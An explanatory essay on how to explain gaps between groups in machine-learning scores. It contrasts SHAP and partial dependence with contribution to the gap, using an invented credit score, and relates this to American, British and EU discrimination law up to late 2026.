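# Explaining group-level bias in machine-learning models

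## How explaining a gap between groups differs from explaining feature effects

A machine-learning model is a rule that a computer has fitted to past cases. It turns information about a new case into an output, such as a credit score, a predicted risk of illness, or a yes or no to a job application. Each piece of information is an input, or feature. Models often give one group of people better results than another. Analysts usually call this difference a group disparity, or gap. They measure it by subtracting the disadvantaged group's average score, selection rate (the share of people who get the loan or the job) or error rate from the advantaged group's.

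Most concern is about groups that differ in a protected attribute, a characteristic such as race, sex or age on which the law forbids discrimination. A gap can appear even when the protected attribute is not an input, because other inputs, called proxies, may carry information about it. *Explainability for Fair Machine Learning* (Begley, Schwedes and colleagues, 2020) uses census data to predict who earns more than $50,000 a year. In that data, marital status and household relationship are both proxies for sex.

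An auditor, regulator, expert witness or developer may have to explain such a gap. Whether the gap amounts to unlawful discrimination is a separate question with its own legal tests. Researchers designed the best-known tools for explaining models to describe feature effects instead. A feature effect is how much the model's output changes when one input changes and the others stay fixed. The input with the largest effect is sometimes the source of the gap, but it can also contribute nothing to it, even in a model simple enough to work through by hand.

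### How the standard tools describe a model

In some models, the formula shows the effect of each input. If a score adds 4 points for each unit of payment record, that effect is the same for everybody. In a neural network or a model that combines hundreds of decision trees, an input's effect may differ from person to person, and nobody can determine it just by reading the formula.

The partial dependence plot, which the statistician Jerome Friedman proposed in 2001, gets round this by averaging. Pick an input, say income, and a value, say 20,000. Give every person in the data that income, leave the rest of each record alone, run the model on all the altered records and average the outputs. Then do the same for 21,000, and so on, and draw the curve. In the notation of Zhao and Hastie (2019), in *Causal Interpretations of Black-Box Models*, slightly simplified, the height of the curve at the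 value x is

ḡ(x) = (1/n) × Σᵢ g(x, cᵢ)

where g is the model, n the number of people and cᵢ everything else in person i's record. If the model just adds up separate effects of its inputs, the curve recovers the effect of the chosen one exactly, up to a constant.

A plot like this is a global explanation, which describes how a model uses its inputs across a whole population. A local explanation deals with a single case. *Beyond Model Interpretability* (Smart and Kasirzadeh, 2024) gives the example of telling a rejected loan applicant that they would have been approved if their income had been $5,000 higher.

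SHAP, short for Shapley additive explanations, starts from the single case. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, introduced it as a way to divide one prediction among the inputs. Suppose a model gives one applicant 50 points and the average applicant 65. SHAP splits the shortfall of 15 points, using a rule that Lloyd Shapley devised in 1953 for sharing a team's earnings among its players. Let the inputs join one at a time, note how far each moves the prediction as it joins, and average over every order in which they could join. For input i the share is

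φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

Here n is the number of inputs, and the sum runs over every set S of inputs that leaves out i. The term v(S) is the model's average output when the inputs in S have this person's values and the others vary. The first bracket is the fraction of all orderings of the inputs in which exactly the members of S come before i. The second bracket is the change in the average output when input i is added to S.

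The averaging matters when inputs work together. For example, a model might add 10 points for applicants who have both a clean payment record and an old account, but none for either alone. If we start from an applicant with neither and add the inputs one at a time, whichever comes second seems to add all 10 points. Averaging over the two possible orders gives each input 5. The shares always add up to the difference between this prediction and the average one, and Lundberg and Lee showed that Shapley's method is the only one of its type with that property and two other modest ones.

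To turn these local values into a global explanation, practitioners usually drop the plus and minus signs, average each input's values over everyone, and rank the inputs by the result. Okeson, Caruana and colleagues (2021), in *Summarize with Caution*, interviewed ten developers who used such tools. All ten relied on this ranking somewhere in their work, though they knew it had pitfalls. *The Effect of Enforcing Fairness on Reshaping Explanations in Machine Learning Models* (2025) still gives the mean absolute value as the typical measure. The ranking doesn't show the direction of an effect, as the lecture slides for LMU's *Interpretable Machine Learning* point out. That does little harm when finding out which inputs the model relies on, but it is a serious loss when comparing groups, because an input that raises everyone in one group by 4 points and lowers everyone in the other by 4 gets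 the same importance as an input that raises half of each group by 4 and lowers the other half by 4.

### A six-point gap in an invented credit score

Take a credit score with three inputs:

score = 30 + 4 × payment record + 1 × years at address + 2 × accounts in good standing

The score and the people it applies to are invented. The people fall into two groups of equal size, A and B. Payment record averages 5 in both groups. Members of A have lived at their address for an average of 12 years and hold an average of 3 accounts in good standing, compared with 4 years and 4 accounts for members of B. Within each group, every input has a standard deviation (the usual measure of spread around the average) of 2. Group A therefore averages 30 + 20 + 12 + 6 = 68 points and group B averages 30 + 20 + 4 + 8 = 62, a gap of six points.

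Now rank the inputs by how much they spread the scores out, which means multiplying each effect by the standard deviation of its input among all applicants. Payment record comes to 4 × 2 = 8.0 points. Years at address scatter more widely in the whole population than in either group, because the group averages lie 4 years on either side of the common average of 8. The variance is 2² + 4² = 20, the standard deviation about 4.5, and the spread in the score about 4.5 points. For accounts the same sum gives about 4.1. (The mean absolute SHAP values would be roughly 6.4, 4.0 and 3.3 if each input followed a bell curve within each group, so the order is the same.)

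Payment record ranks clearly first, but it contributes nothing to the gap, because the two groups have the same average record and it adds 20 points to both A and B. An analyst who took the ranking for an explanation of the gap would therefore start with the wrong feature.

SHAP values do give the right answer here if the signs stay on. Lundberg and Lee show that in a linear model with independent inputs, the SHAP value of an input for one person is

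effect × (that person's value − the average value)

Average this over group A, average it over group B, and subtract. The overall average appears in both terms and cancels, which leaves

contribution to the gap = effect × (mean in A − mean in B)

For years at address, the average SHAP value is 1 × (12 − 8) = 4 for A and 1 × (4 − 8) = −4 for B, a difference of 8. Writing out the two group averages and subtracting one from the other gives the same rule without SHAP. The constant 30 cancels, and each input contributes its effect times its difference in means.

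| Input (invented figures) | Effect per unit | Mean in A | Mean in B | Spread in the score | Contribution to the gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Payment record | 4 | 5 | 5 | 8.0 | 0 |
| Years at address | 1 | 12 | 4 | 4.5 | 8 |
| Accounts in good standing | 2 | 3 | 4 | 4.1 | −2 |

The contributions add up to six points. Years at address has the smallest effect per unit of any input, but it contributes more than the whole gap. Accounts in good standing narrow the gap, so a lender who removed that input from the formula and changed nothing else would widen the gap to eight points.

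The rule is exact for average scores in a linear model. It is less useful when the lender applies a cut-off or the model's effects are nonlinear, because the gap then depends on more than the groups' averages. For example, two groups with the same average payment record can have different approval rates if one group's records vary more than the other's. More general methods apply Shapley's rule to the gap itself.

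Part of the difficulty is that "importance" has several meanings. Zhao and Hastie, following earlier work by Jiang and Owen, list three: a large influence on the model's output, a large contribution to the model's accuracy, or a causal influence on the outcome in the world. A contribution to a gap between groups is a fourth. An input that is important in one of the first three senses may also contribute to the gap, but it doesn't have to. In the model that Begley and colleagues trained, marital status contributed most to accuracy and also a good deal to the gap.

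### Why a gap depends on the population too

The effects 4, 1 and 2 depend only on the model's formula, while the contributions 0, 8 and −2 also depend on the population. If the lender used the same formula in another invented town, where both groups had lived at their address for 8 years on average and held equally many accounts, the gap would be zero.

A gap can also be zero because the inputs' contributions cancel. In a third town, A averages 6 years at address and B averages 4, while the average numbers of accounts are still 3 and 4. The contributions are now 2 and −2, which add to zero. *Shapley meets Rawls* (2026) points out that equal outcomes overall do not imply that each input contributes equally in both groups, since positive and negative differences can cancel. *Explanation-Aware Fairness Beyond Output Parity* (2026) finds the same possibility in models that classify medical images,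 and proposes a ratio that measures how much of the difference cancels in the sum.

*Explaining quantitative measures of fairness*, a tutorial in SHAP's documentation, includes a simulation in which two errors cancel out on average but still harm some women. The simulated lender's records understate women's job history, which makes women look riskier, and also miss some of their defaults, which makes them look safer. The model learns the second error through a record of purchases from "brand X", an input that correlates with sex. Because the errors offset each other on average, the test for a gap doesn't detect them. But a woman who doesn't shop at brand X is affected only by the first error, so her credit score is worse than it should be.

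A feature's effect can also change drastically while the gap hardly moves. Begley and colleagues retrained their earnings model with a penalty on the influence of sex until the output no longer depended on that input, but the gap only fell from 0.193 to 0.184. The old and new models agreed on more than 98% of the test cases because the new one relied more on marital status and relationship. A global explanation of the retrained model would correctly put the effect of sex at zero, but it would be wrong to conclude from this that the model's results were now the same for men and women.

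In epidemiology, Rose (1985) addressed a version of this problem in *Sick individuals and sick populations* by separating the causes of individual cases from the causes of a population's rate of disease. Blood pressure varied about as much among Kenyan nomads as among London civil servants, and the same causes might well explain the differences between individuals in both groups. But they would not explain why the whole distribution was higher in London. As an extreme case, Rose imagined a country where everyone smokes twenty cigarettes a day. Studies within that country would lead researchers to conclude that lung cancer was a genetic disease, since smoking would not distinguish the sick from the healthy. Similarly, in the credit score example, payment record explains much of the difference between applicants within a group but none of the gap between the groups.

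Sometimes an investigator wants to exclude population differences from an explanation. *Do Fair Models Reason Fairly?* (2026) asks whether a credit model treats similar applicants by the same reasoning whatever their group. Suppose the model weighs income identically for everyone, and attributions are measured from each group's average. An applicant with an income of 60 in a group that averages 50 gets an attribution proportional to 10, while one with 62 in a group that averages 55 gets an attribution proportional to 7. The difference comes largely from the group averages, and for that paper's purpose it is a spurious term to remove. An explanation of a gap between groups should keep differences between group averages, because they are a large part of what needs explaining.

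### Three questions that begin with "why"

*Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* (2017) adopts a definition from philosophy in which an explanation is an answer to a why-question. There are at least three such questions about a model that scores people.

One question is why a particular applicant was refused. Suppose an applicant from group B has a payment record of 2, has lived at the same address for 4 years and has 4 accounts. They score 50, when the average is 65. The SHAP values are −12 for payment record, −4 for years at address and +1 for accounts. The applicant was refused mostly because of their payment record, even though that input contributes nothing to the gap between A and B.

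Explaining a gap between groups is different from explaining why the score changes as it does when an input changes. Feature effects and partial dependence plots explain the change in score, and that explanation is the same whichever groups apply.

Philosophers call the question of why the two groups fare differently contrastive, because it compares one thing with another. Miller (2018), in *Contrastive Explanation*, gives the example of a program that labels pictures of birds. The beak, feathers and wings might explain why it labelled a picture a crow. The beak can't explain why it chose crow *rather than magpie*, since magpies have beaks too, but the magpie's white patches can. Miller adopts the philosopher Peter Lipton's rule that the answer to a contrastive question should cite a cause on one side that has no counterpart on the other. He also borrows a classification that lists the group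 question as a separate form, "why does object *a* have property P, while object *b* has property Q?" The linear rule is a simple arithmetical case of Lipton's. Whatever the groups share cancels in the subtraction, so payment record, like the beak, doesn't explain the difference.

How we explain a gap between groups depends on what we are comparing. Miller retells the philosopher Alan Garfinkel's story of the bank robber Willie Sutton, who said he robbed banks because that's where the money is. That explains why he robbed banks rather than other places, but not why he robbed at all. Similarly, if we ask why group A's scores differ from group B's, the explanation is that A's members have lived longer at their addresses. If we ask why this lender's score shows a gap when a rival's doesn't, the explanation may be that this lender chose to count years at address. Both explanations can be true,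 but they differ on who could have acted differently.

Smart and Kasirzadeh argue on similar grounds that an explanation is adequate only relative to the question someone has asked. In their invented hiring model, SHAP attributes 0.4 of one man's score to his ten years of leadership experience and 0.2 of one woman's score to her seven. This helps explain the two candidates' scores, but not why women as a group score lower. Their imagined auditors trace the group gap partly to a penalty of 0.1 for each year of a career break longer than six months. Among the women, 40% have such breaks, averaging 2.5 years, compared with 10% of the men, whose breaks average one year. The average penalty is therefore about 0.10 across all women and 0.01 across all men, so breaks contribute about 0.09 to the gap. Smart and Kasirzadeh would also want to explain why women's careers have more breaks, which requires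 looking at who is expected to raise children.

### Changing an input and changing the world

Effects and contributions are causal in the sense that changing a model's input changes its output. Changing years at address from 4 to 12, with the other inputs fixed, raises the invented score by exactly 8 points. But the score might change by a different amount if a person stayed at the same address for eight more years, because they might also build up accounts in that time. If every four years brought one more account in good standing, eight years would bring two, and the score would rise by 12 points.

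Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019), in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, formally distinguish a person's true features from the values entered into the algorithm. This distinction affects how SHAP values should be computed, because the formula needs a rule for the inputs outside S, the set of known inputs. Lundberg and Lee's definition draws those inputs from their distribution conditional on the known ones, but in practice they often approximate this by varying them independently of the known ones. Janzing and colleagues argue that the approximation is correct and the definition is wrong. In their example, a model copies its first input and ignores its second, and the two inputs are always equal, either both 0 or both 1 with equal probability. When both are 1, the output is 0.5 above its average. The original definition attributes 0.25 to each input, including the one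 the model ignores, while independent variation attributes the full 0.5 to the first input and nothing to the second.

That is a good argument if the question is what the algorithm does with its inputs. *Causal Shapley Values* (2020) instead deliberately includes the causal links between real features in the explanation. Partial dependence holds the other inputs fixed, so it has the same limitation as the version of SHAP that Janzing and colleagues defend. In *Causal Dependence Plots*, Loftus, Bynum and Hansen (2023) simulate a world where parental income raises school funding, and both affect graduates' salaries. Raising parental income from 0 to 1 on their scale lowers the salary by 1 if funding is held fixed, but raises it by 1 if funding is allowed to respond.

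Zhao and Hastie show that a partial dependence plot can be read as an input's causal effect on the outcome only under strict conditions. The model must predict well, the plotted input must not cause any of the other inputs, and those other inputs must account for every common cause of the plotted input and the outcome. They try this on air pollution and house prices around Boston, where pollution plausibly does not cause the other inputs, such as the share of industrial land. They still leave open whether the fall in prices at high pollution levels is causal. Years at address would be a harder case, because how often a person has had to move may affect much else in their credit file.

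The right remedy for a gap depends on its cause, which a breakdown of the model's score by input may not reveal. Another simulation in the SHAP tutorial understates women's incomes by random amounts of up to 30,000. The trained model then rates women as higher risk, and the breakdown correctly attributes the gap to reported income. The tutorial acknowledges that the breakdown would look the same if women really earned less. If the records are wrong, the lender should correct them, which would make the model more accurate and the gap smaller. If women really do earn less, the lender has to decide how to treat that difference. Telling these cases apart requires evidence about how the incomes were recorded. Separating the direct, indirect and spurious effects of group membership requires a causal model of the people as well as a description of the score.

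## What legal findings of discrimination require to be explained

The explanation someone needs for a gap between groups depends on what they have to prove, and an explanation that settles one legal question can be useless for another. A person who sues a lender may have to show that one rule in its credit score caused the gap, or that the lender treated them worse because of their race. The lender may have to show why it needs the rule.

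Discrimination law in America and Europe covers two kinds of conduct. Disparate treatment, called direct discrimination in Britain and Europe, means treating someone worse because of a protected attribute. Disparate impact, or indirect discrimination, means applying a neutral rule that disadvantages a protected group and has no adequate justification.

### The American sequence

The American doctrine began with *Griggs v. Duke Power Co.* (1971). The company required a high-school education or a passing score on a general intelligence test for certain jobs. Both requirements held back black applicants and employees, and neither had much to do with job performance. Although the lower courts had found no intent to discriminate, the US Supreme Court ruled against the company under Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964, the main federal law against discrimination at work.

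Congress wrote a version of the test into Title VII in 1991. The Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel, in *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII* (2026), describes how a claim now proceeds. The claimant must show that a particular employment practice causes a disparate impact. The employer can then defend the practice by showing that it is job-related and consistent with business necessity. If the employer succeeds, the claimant can still win by identifying a less discriminatory alternative that would serve the employer equally well and showing that the employer refuses to adopt it.

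The claimant has to identify a specific practice because many things besides the employer's conduct can produce a gap. In *Wards Cove Packing Co. v. Atonio* (1989), most production-line workers at an Alaskan salmon cannery were non-white, while most workers in its other jobs were white. The Supreme Court held that this contrast alone was not enough, and that the workers had to identify the specific hiring practices responsible. Congress overrode another part of the decision in 1991 but kept this requirement.

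Title VII covers employment, but suppose a court applied the same steps to the invented credit score. The claimant would point to the lender's decision to count years at address, which contributes eight points to the six-point gap. The lender would have to justify that decision. It would not have to justify counting payment record, which contributes nothing to the gap, because Title VII does not require a defendant to justify a practice that it shows does not cause the disparity.

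As an exception, Title VII allows a court to treat a whole decision process as one practice if the claimant can demonstrate that its elements "are not capable of separation for analysis". The invented score wouldn't qualify, since it only adds up three inputs. A neural network with hundreds of interacting inputs is a better candidate. Shapley's rule can divide any model's output among its inputs, but that doesn't make every model separable, as a defendant might argue. The rule also divides points that two inputs produce only together, and dividing a joint effect by convention doesn't show that either input had that effect by itself.

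The Supreme Court returned to causation in *Texas Department of Housing and Community Affairs v. Inclusive Communities Project* (2015). A Texas agency distributed federal tax credits to developers of low-income housing. A Dallas non-profit argued that the agency approved too many projects in mostly black inner-city areas and too few in white suburbs, which helped keep the city segregated. The Court ruled, five to four, that the Fair Housing Act, the federal law against housing discrimination, allows disparate-impact claims. It also said a claim based on a statistical disparity must fail unless the claimant can point to a policy that causes it. The Court called this a "robust causality requirement" and said it protected defendants from liability for "racial disparities they did not create". If federal law left the agency little discretion, for example, the agency's own policy might not be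 the cause. When the case went back to the trial court, the non-profit lost because it had not identified a specific policy that produced the disparity.

A strict reading of "did not create" would clear most defendants, including the invented lender, which didn't make members of group B move house more often. But Duke Power didn't create the differences in schooling that its diploma requirement brought into its workforce either, and it still lost. A federal appeals court rejected the strict reading in *Reyes v. Waples Mobile Home Park* (2018), where a landlord required every adult tenant to prove legal residence in the country. The trial judge had reasoned that the rule affected the claimants because they lacked papers, not because they were Latino. The appeals court replied that this reasoning would rule out nearly every disparate-impact claim, and accepted statistics showing that the rule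 fell far more heavily on Latinos. On the appeals court's reading, an explanation has to show how the gap would change without the defendant's rule, but not that the defendant caused the underlying difference between the groups.

### Showing that there is a gap

Claimants usually prove the disparity itself with statistics. The best-known American rule of thumb comes from the Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures, which four federal agencies adopted in 1978. If a group's selection rate is less than four-fifths (80%) of the rate for the group with the highest rate, federal agencies generally regard the difference as evidence of a disparate impact.

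Lenders' analysts use the same ratio, so we can apply it to the invented score. If the three inputs vary independently within each group and follow bell curves, scores have a standard deviation of about 9.2 around the group averages of 68 and 62. The table shows roughly how many people the lender would approve at two cut-offs.

| Cut-off (invented) | Applicants in each group | Approved in A | Approved in B | Ratio | Difference in standard deviations |
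|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 65 | 10 | 6 | 4 | 0.67 | 0.9 |
| 65 | 1,000 | 628 | 372 | 0.59 | 11.4 |
| 50 | 1,000 | 975 | 905 | 0.93 | 6.6 |

With the same six-point gap, B's approval rate is well below four-fifths of A's at a cut-off of 65 and well above it at 50. The ratio also depends on whether we count approvals or refusals. At the lower cut-off, B's approval rate is 93% of A's, but the lender refuses nearly four times as many members of B as of A (95 against 25).

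The last column is a significance test. It divides the difference in approval rates by the standard deviation expected if both groups had the same chance of approval. In two cases from 1977, *Castaneda v. Partida* and *Hazelwood School District v. United States*, the Supreme Court treated differences of more than two or three standard deviations as suspicious. With ten applicants in each group, the lender fails the four-fifths rule, but the difference could easily be due to chance. The lender passes with a thousand in each group and a cut-off of 50, even though chance is not a plausible explanation for that difference. Under the Guidelines, agencies may disregard a low ratio based on very small numbers, and may act on a smaller difference that is significant both statistically and in practice.

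For a lender with a million applicants, almost any gap between groups will be statistically significant. Statistical significance rules out chance as the explanation but leaves open every other one, including differences unrelated to the disputed rule.

### Whom to compare

Statistics also depend on the comparison pool, the set of people whose results the analyst compares. In *Wards Cove*, the Supreme Court objected to comparing cannery workers with employees in other jobs, because many cannery workers may have been unqualified for those jobs or may not have wanted them. The Court said the proper comparison was with qualified people in the relevant labour market.

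The pool can be narrowed too far. Suppose the invented lender compares only applicants who have lived at their address for equally long. Years at address then contribute nothing to the gap, and the accounts alone put group B two points *ahead*. The lender would be right that people with equal residence show no gap in A's favour, but its comparison would have excluded the effect of the rule that the claimant is challenging.

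Often nobody has recorded who belongs to which group. American rules generally forbid lenders to ask about race, except for mortgages, where they must collect it. Analysts then estimate it, most commonly by a method called Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding, which combines census figures on surnames and neighbourhoods:

P(group | surname, place) ∝ P(group | surname) × P(place | group)

The symbol ∝ means "is proportional to". For example, if 40% of people with the applicant's surname belong to B and 60% to A, and members of B are three times as likely as members of A to live in the applicant's neighbourhood, the weights are 0.4 × 3 = 1.2 for B and 0.6 × 1 = 0.6 for A. The probability that the applicant belongs to B is therefore 1.2 / (1.2 + 0.6), or two-thirds. The analyst counts the applicant as two-thirds of a member of B and one-third of a member of A, and computes weighted averages.

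Weighting scores by the probability of group membership can hide a gap between groups A and B. If every applicant has a probability of one half, the two weighted averages are identical and the estimated gap is zero, whatever the true gap. More generally, if A still outscores B among people who share a surname and a neighbourhood, the estimate will be too small. Some analysts instead assign people to a group only when the probability passes a threshold such as 80%. This excludes many people from mixed neighbourhoods, whose scores may differ from everyone else's, so the estimate can be too large or too small.

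### Essop and Naeem

The UK Supreme Court's *Essop and others v Home Office (UK Border Agency)* (2017) is the leading British case on how fully a claimant must be able to explain a gap between groups. The judgment decided two cases together, one in which nobody knew why the rule disadvantaged the group and one in which everybody knew.

Mr Essop was an immigration officer and one of 49 claimants. Home Office staff had to pass a general test called the Core Skills Assessment to be eligible for promotion to certain grades. In 2010 a firm of occupational psychologists reported that the pass rate of black and minority ethnic candidates was 40.3% of the white rate, and that the pass rate of candidates aged 35 or over was 37.4% of the rate for younger candidates. Both ratios are about half the 80% threshold in the American four-fifths rule. According to the judgment, reproduced in Employment Cases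 Update's *Essop & Ors v UK Border Agency*, the likelihood of either result arising by chance was 0.1%. But no one could identify what about the test caused the disparities.

The Home Office argued that the claimants had to prove the reason for their group's disadvantage. The first tribunal agreed, an appeal tribunal disagreed, and the Court of Appeal sided with the Home Office, adding that each claimant must have failed for that same reason. The Supreme Court unanimously reversed this. Lady Hale, who gave the judgment, pointed out that no British or European definition of indirect discrimination since 1975 had expressly required an explanation of the disadvantage. The reason is sometimes obvious, as when a minimum height excludes more women than men. But there is no generally accepted explanation of why women have on average achieved lower chess grades than men, and an employer who demanded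 a high chess grade would still put women at a disadvantage.

Claimants must still show a causal link between the rule and the disadvantage, for the group and for themselves. The Home Office had asked how anyone could know that an individual had suffered "that disadvantage", the same one as the group, without knowing the reason for it. Lady Hale answered that the disadvantage was failing the test, and a claimant who failed had suffered it. The Home Office also worried that undeserving claimants would benefit from the others' claims. She answered that an employer can defend itself by showing that a particular candidate failed because they didn't prepare, arrived at the wrong time or left the test unfinished.

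Mr Naeem, an imam, worked as a prison chaplain and became a salaried employee in 2004. Chaplains' pay rose with each year of service, and at that time it took 17 years to reach the top of the scale. Until 2002, the Prison Service had employed Muslim chaplains only by the session because it thought there were too few Muslim prisoners to justify salaries. Many Christian chaplains had therefore served longer. In April 2011, Christian chaplains earned £33,811 on average and Muslim chaplains £31,847, a gap of £1,964. A Christian and a Muslim with the same start date and the same appraisals would have earned the same.

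The Court of Appeal had rejected the claim because the chaplains' later start dates did not reflect anything peculiar to them as Muslims. Lady Hale replied that doing more of the childcare is not peculiar to womanhood either, yet courts had accepted that rewarding length of service can disadvantage women because they do more of it. An earlier tribunal had tried to exclude everyone employed before 2002 from the comparison, which would have eliminated the gap. The Supreme Court held that the comparison should include all the chaplains whom the pay scale affected.

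Mr Naeem won on causation but lost on justification. An employer can defend a rule that disadvantages a group by showing that it is a proportionate means of achieving a legitimate aim. The Prison Service had already begun moving to a pay scale that took only six years to climb, but a public-sector pay freeze interrupted the change. The original tribunal found that the remaining disadvantage was no more than an orderly transition required. The appeal tribunal suggested quicker remedies, such as backdating his service or giving him an extra increment, but the Supreme Court would not overturn the original finding of fact.

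The invented credit score closely resembles Naeem's case. The lender rewards time at an address, and members of group B have spent less time at theirs, which produces the eight-point gap. Lady Hale called both the rule and the reason for the disadvantage "but for" causes, since removing either would solve the problem. Here, the gap would vanish if the lender stopped counting years at address or if the groups came to have equal years. A British claimant only has to establish the lender's part in the gap, not why members of B move more often.

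Essop's case could matter more for complicated models. The claimants challenged the test as a whole and didn't have to identify the questions that caused the gap in results, so by analogy a claimant might challenge an entire score. An American claimant would first have to show that the score's elements are inseparable. Even in Britain, the reason for a gap remains useful evidence. Lady Hale noted that it can make the causal link easier to prove, and without it a tribunal will find it harder to judge whether a modified test would serve the same purpose with less harm.

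### When the reason for the treatment is the issue

In a claim of direct discrimination, the protected attribute must be the reason for the treatment. A gap between groups can support such a claim, but an applicant rejected because of her race has a claim even if the employer hires both groups at the same rate.

The reason need not be hostile, or even conscious. In *James v Eastleigh Borough Council* (1990), a council let people of pension age into its swimming pool free. The pension age was 60 for women and 65 for men, so Mr James, who was 61, had to pay while his wife of the same age did not. The House of Lords held that this was direct discrimination, even though the council meant only to help pensioners, because pension age corresponded exactly to sex for people of their age. Lady Hale remarked in *Essop* that if every minority candidate had failed the test, that case would have been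 closer to direct discrimination, because the test would have been a proxy for race.

Using an input that correlates imperfectly with a protected characteristic is not necessarily the same as using the characteristic itself. In *Hazen Paper Co. v. Biggins* (1993), the US Supreme Court considered an employer accused of dismissing a 62-year-old man to stop him from qualifying for a pension, which required ten years' service. Older workers tend to have served longer, but the Court held that a decision based on years of service is not necessarily based on age. Intention to discriminate also matters in American law, so a claimant may need evidence of why the developers chose an input as well as how the model uses it.

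Begley and colleagues' retrained earnings model ignored sex but kept nearly all of its gap. Ignoring sex would help the model's owner answer a charge of direct discrimination, but the owner would still have to justify the gap against a claim of indirect discrimination.

### Systems that claimants cannot see into

Claimants may be unable to prove what a rule does if only the defendant knows the rule. The European Court of Justice dealt with this problem in *Danfoss* (1989). A Danish company paid everyone in a grade the same basic wage, then added individual supplements based on criteria such as flexibility, training and seniority. Employees knew what they earned but not how much each criterion had added. Among 157 workers, men earned 6.85% more than women on average.

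The Court held that if a pay system totally lacks transparency, and a woman shows that women earn less than men on average across a relatively large number of employees, the employer must prove that the system doesn't discriminate. This means the employer has to explain how it applied its criteria, and risks losing the case if it cannot. Later European directives shifted the burden of proof more generally, once claimants establish facts from which a court may presume discrimination. The UK's Equality Act 2010 contains a similar rule.

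The *Danfoss* rule is a stronger remedy for opacity than Title VII's rule on inseparable processes. An American claimant who proves that a system's elements are inseparable may treat it as one practice, but must still prove that it causes the disparity. *Danfoss* concerned pay, so applying it to an opaque scoring model requires an analogy, though a natural one. The larger practical difficulty is that the claimant first needs the group averages. In *Meister* (2012), the same court held that a rejected job applicant had no right to know whether the employer had hired someone else, or on what criteria, although a court could take into account the employer's refusal to disclose any information.

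### Explanations owed to individuals

People do have some rights to an explanation of decisions about themselves. An American lender that refuses credit must use an adverse-action notice to give the applicant its specific principal reasons or tell them how to obtain those reasons. The official commentary on the rule allows the lender to write "length of residence" without explaining that the residence was too short. In the invented example, the applicant from group B who scored 50 might learn that the reasons were payment record and length of residence. Both would be true, but the applicant could not find out that only one of them contributes to the gap.

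The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) entitles people to meaningful information about the logic behind certain automated decisions. In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), a mobile phone company had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract after an automated credit check. The Court of Justice held that she was entitled to an intelligible explanation of how the credit check had used her data to reach its result. A complicated formula would not be enough, but it might be enough to tell her how much the outcome would have changed if her personal data had been different.

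Such an explanation describes a feature's effect for one person, and it would be the same whether the customer belonged to a group that the score favoured or one that it disadvantaged. Article 86 of the EU's AI Act gives people affected by certain high-risk systems a right to an explanation of the system's role and the main elements of the decision, which also concerns only one case. Somebody who collected thousands of these explanations, together with the recipients' group membership, could begin to study a gap between groups, but an individual recipient could not.

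### American law in late 2026

Disparate-impact law in the United States is changing. An executive order of April 2025 made it federal policy to eliminate this form of liability "in all contexts to the maximum degree possible". A president can't repeal a statute, but agencies can rewrite their own rules and stop bringing cases. In December 2025, the Justice Department removed disparate-impact provisions from its rules for recipients of federal funds. HUD (2026), the federal housing department, proposed in January to repeal its own rule. The Education Department dropped its standard in July, according to ABC News' *Education Department rescinds disparate impact rule* (2026). The Federal Trade Commission stopped enforcing disparate-impact claims in August, as Berry (2026) reported in *FTC, like CFPB and others, won't enforce disparate impact*.

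The change matters most for credit. Since 1977, federal rules under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act had included an "effects test" modelled on *Griggs*. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), which now writes those rules, removed the test in April 2026. In *Equal Credit Opportunity Act (Regulation B)* (2026), the CFPB argues that the Act lacks the language about effects that the Supreme Court has relied on in other statutes. The earlier rules relied on congressional reports from the 1970s, which told courts to look to *Griggs*. The Supreme Court has never decided whether the Act covers discriminatory effects, and since *Loper Bright* (2024) courts need not defer to an agency's reading of a statute. In May, the National Fair Housing Alliance (NFHA) and three co-plaintiffs sued to overturn the new rule, and by late October there was a second suit, according to Law360's *CFPB Faces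 2nd Suit Over Bid To 'Erase' Fair Lending Rules*.

If lenders used the invented score to decide mortgage applications, a claimant could still rely on the Fair Housing Act and *Inclusive Communities*. For a car loan or a credit card, a federal disparate-impact claim would first have to overcome the CFPB's reading of the credit statute. That reading would not affect a disparate-treatment claim.

In employment, the statute remains, but the executive branch now reads it narrowly. The Office of Legal Counsel's opinion, dated June 2026, concludes that a practice need only rationally serve a valid business purpose, that claimants must rule out outside factors and other practices as causes of a disparity, and that they must prove an equally effective alternative. On that view, disparate impact is mainly a way to uncover hidden intent. This is hard to reconcile with *Griggs*, where the company lost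 despite a finding that it had no discriminatory intent, although the opinion argues that there was at least a serious risk of it. National Law Review's *DOJ Concludes EEOC Disparate-Impact Guidelines Violate the Constitution* (2026) points out that the opinion does not end private or state-law claims. The four-fifths rule may also be rescinded. Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance* reports that the agency has sent the White House a proposal to rescind decades-old hiring guidelines, a description that fits the Uniform Guidelines.

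An employer's response to a gap can also be discriminatory. In *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009), the city of New Haven discarded the results of a promotion exam for firefighters because white candidates had done better. The Supreme Court held that this was itself disparate treatment, since the city lacked a "strong basis in evidence" that the exam exposed it to disparate-impact liability. A statistical gap is not enough without evidence that the exam was not job-related, or that an equally valid alternative with less disparate impact was available.

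States can go further than federal agencies. American Banker's *CFPB finalizes new ECOA rule in major fair lending pivot* names California, Massachusetts and New Jersey as having strict rules of their own. An amendment to Illinois's Human Rights Act that took effect in January 2026 bars employers from using AI in ways that have a discriminatory effect. NFHA (2026) welcomed guidance issued in September in which fourteen state attorneys general said they would continue to enforce civil rights protections in lending, housing, employment, education and healthcare.

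### The question for each finding

- For a finding that a disparity exists: among all the people whom the rule affects, how much worse does the protected group do, and could chance account for the difference?
- For an American finding that a specific practice caused it: how much smaller would the gap be if the defendant dropped this practice and kept the rest?
- For treating an American decision process as one practice: can anyone separate the effects of its elements, and if not, how much of the gap does the whole process cause?
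- For a British finding of indirect discrimination: does the rule put the group at a disadvantage, and did it put this claimant at the same disadvantage?
- For business necessity or objective justification: what legitimate need does the practice serve, and how well does it serve that need?
- For a less discriminatory alternative: which available model or practice would meet the same need with a smaller gap?
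- For disparate treatment or direct discrimination: was the protected attribute, or something that stands in for it, the reason for the treatment?
- For an opaque system under *Danfoss*: can the defendant show how the system produced the difference in averages without discriminating?
- For an individual's right to an explanation: which facts about this person led to this decision?

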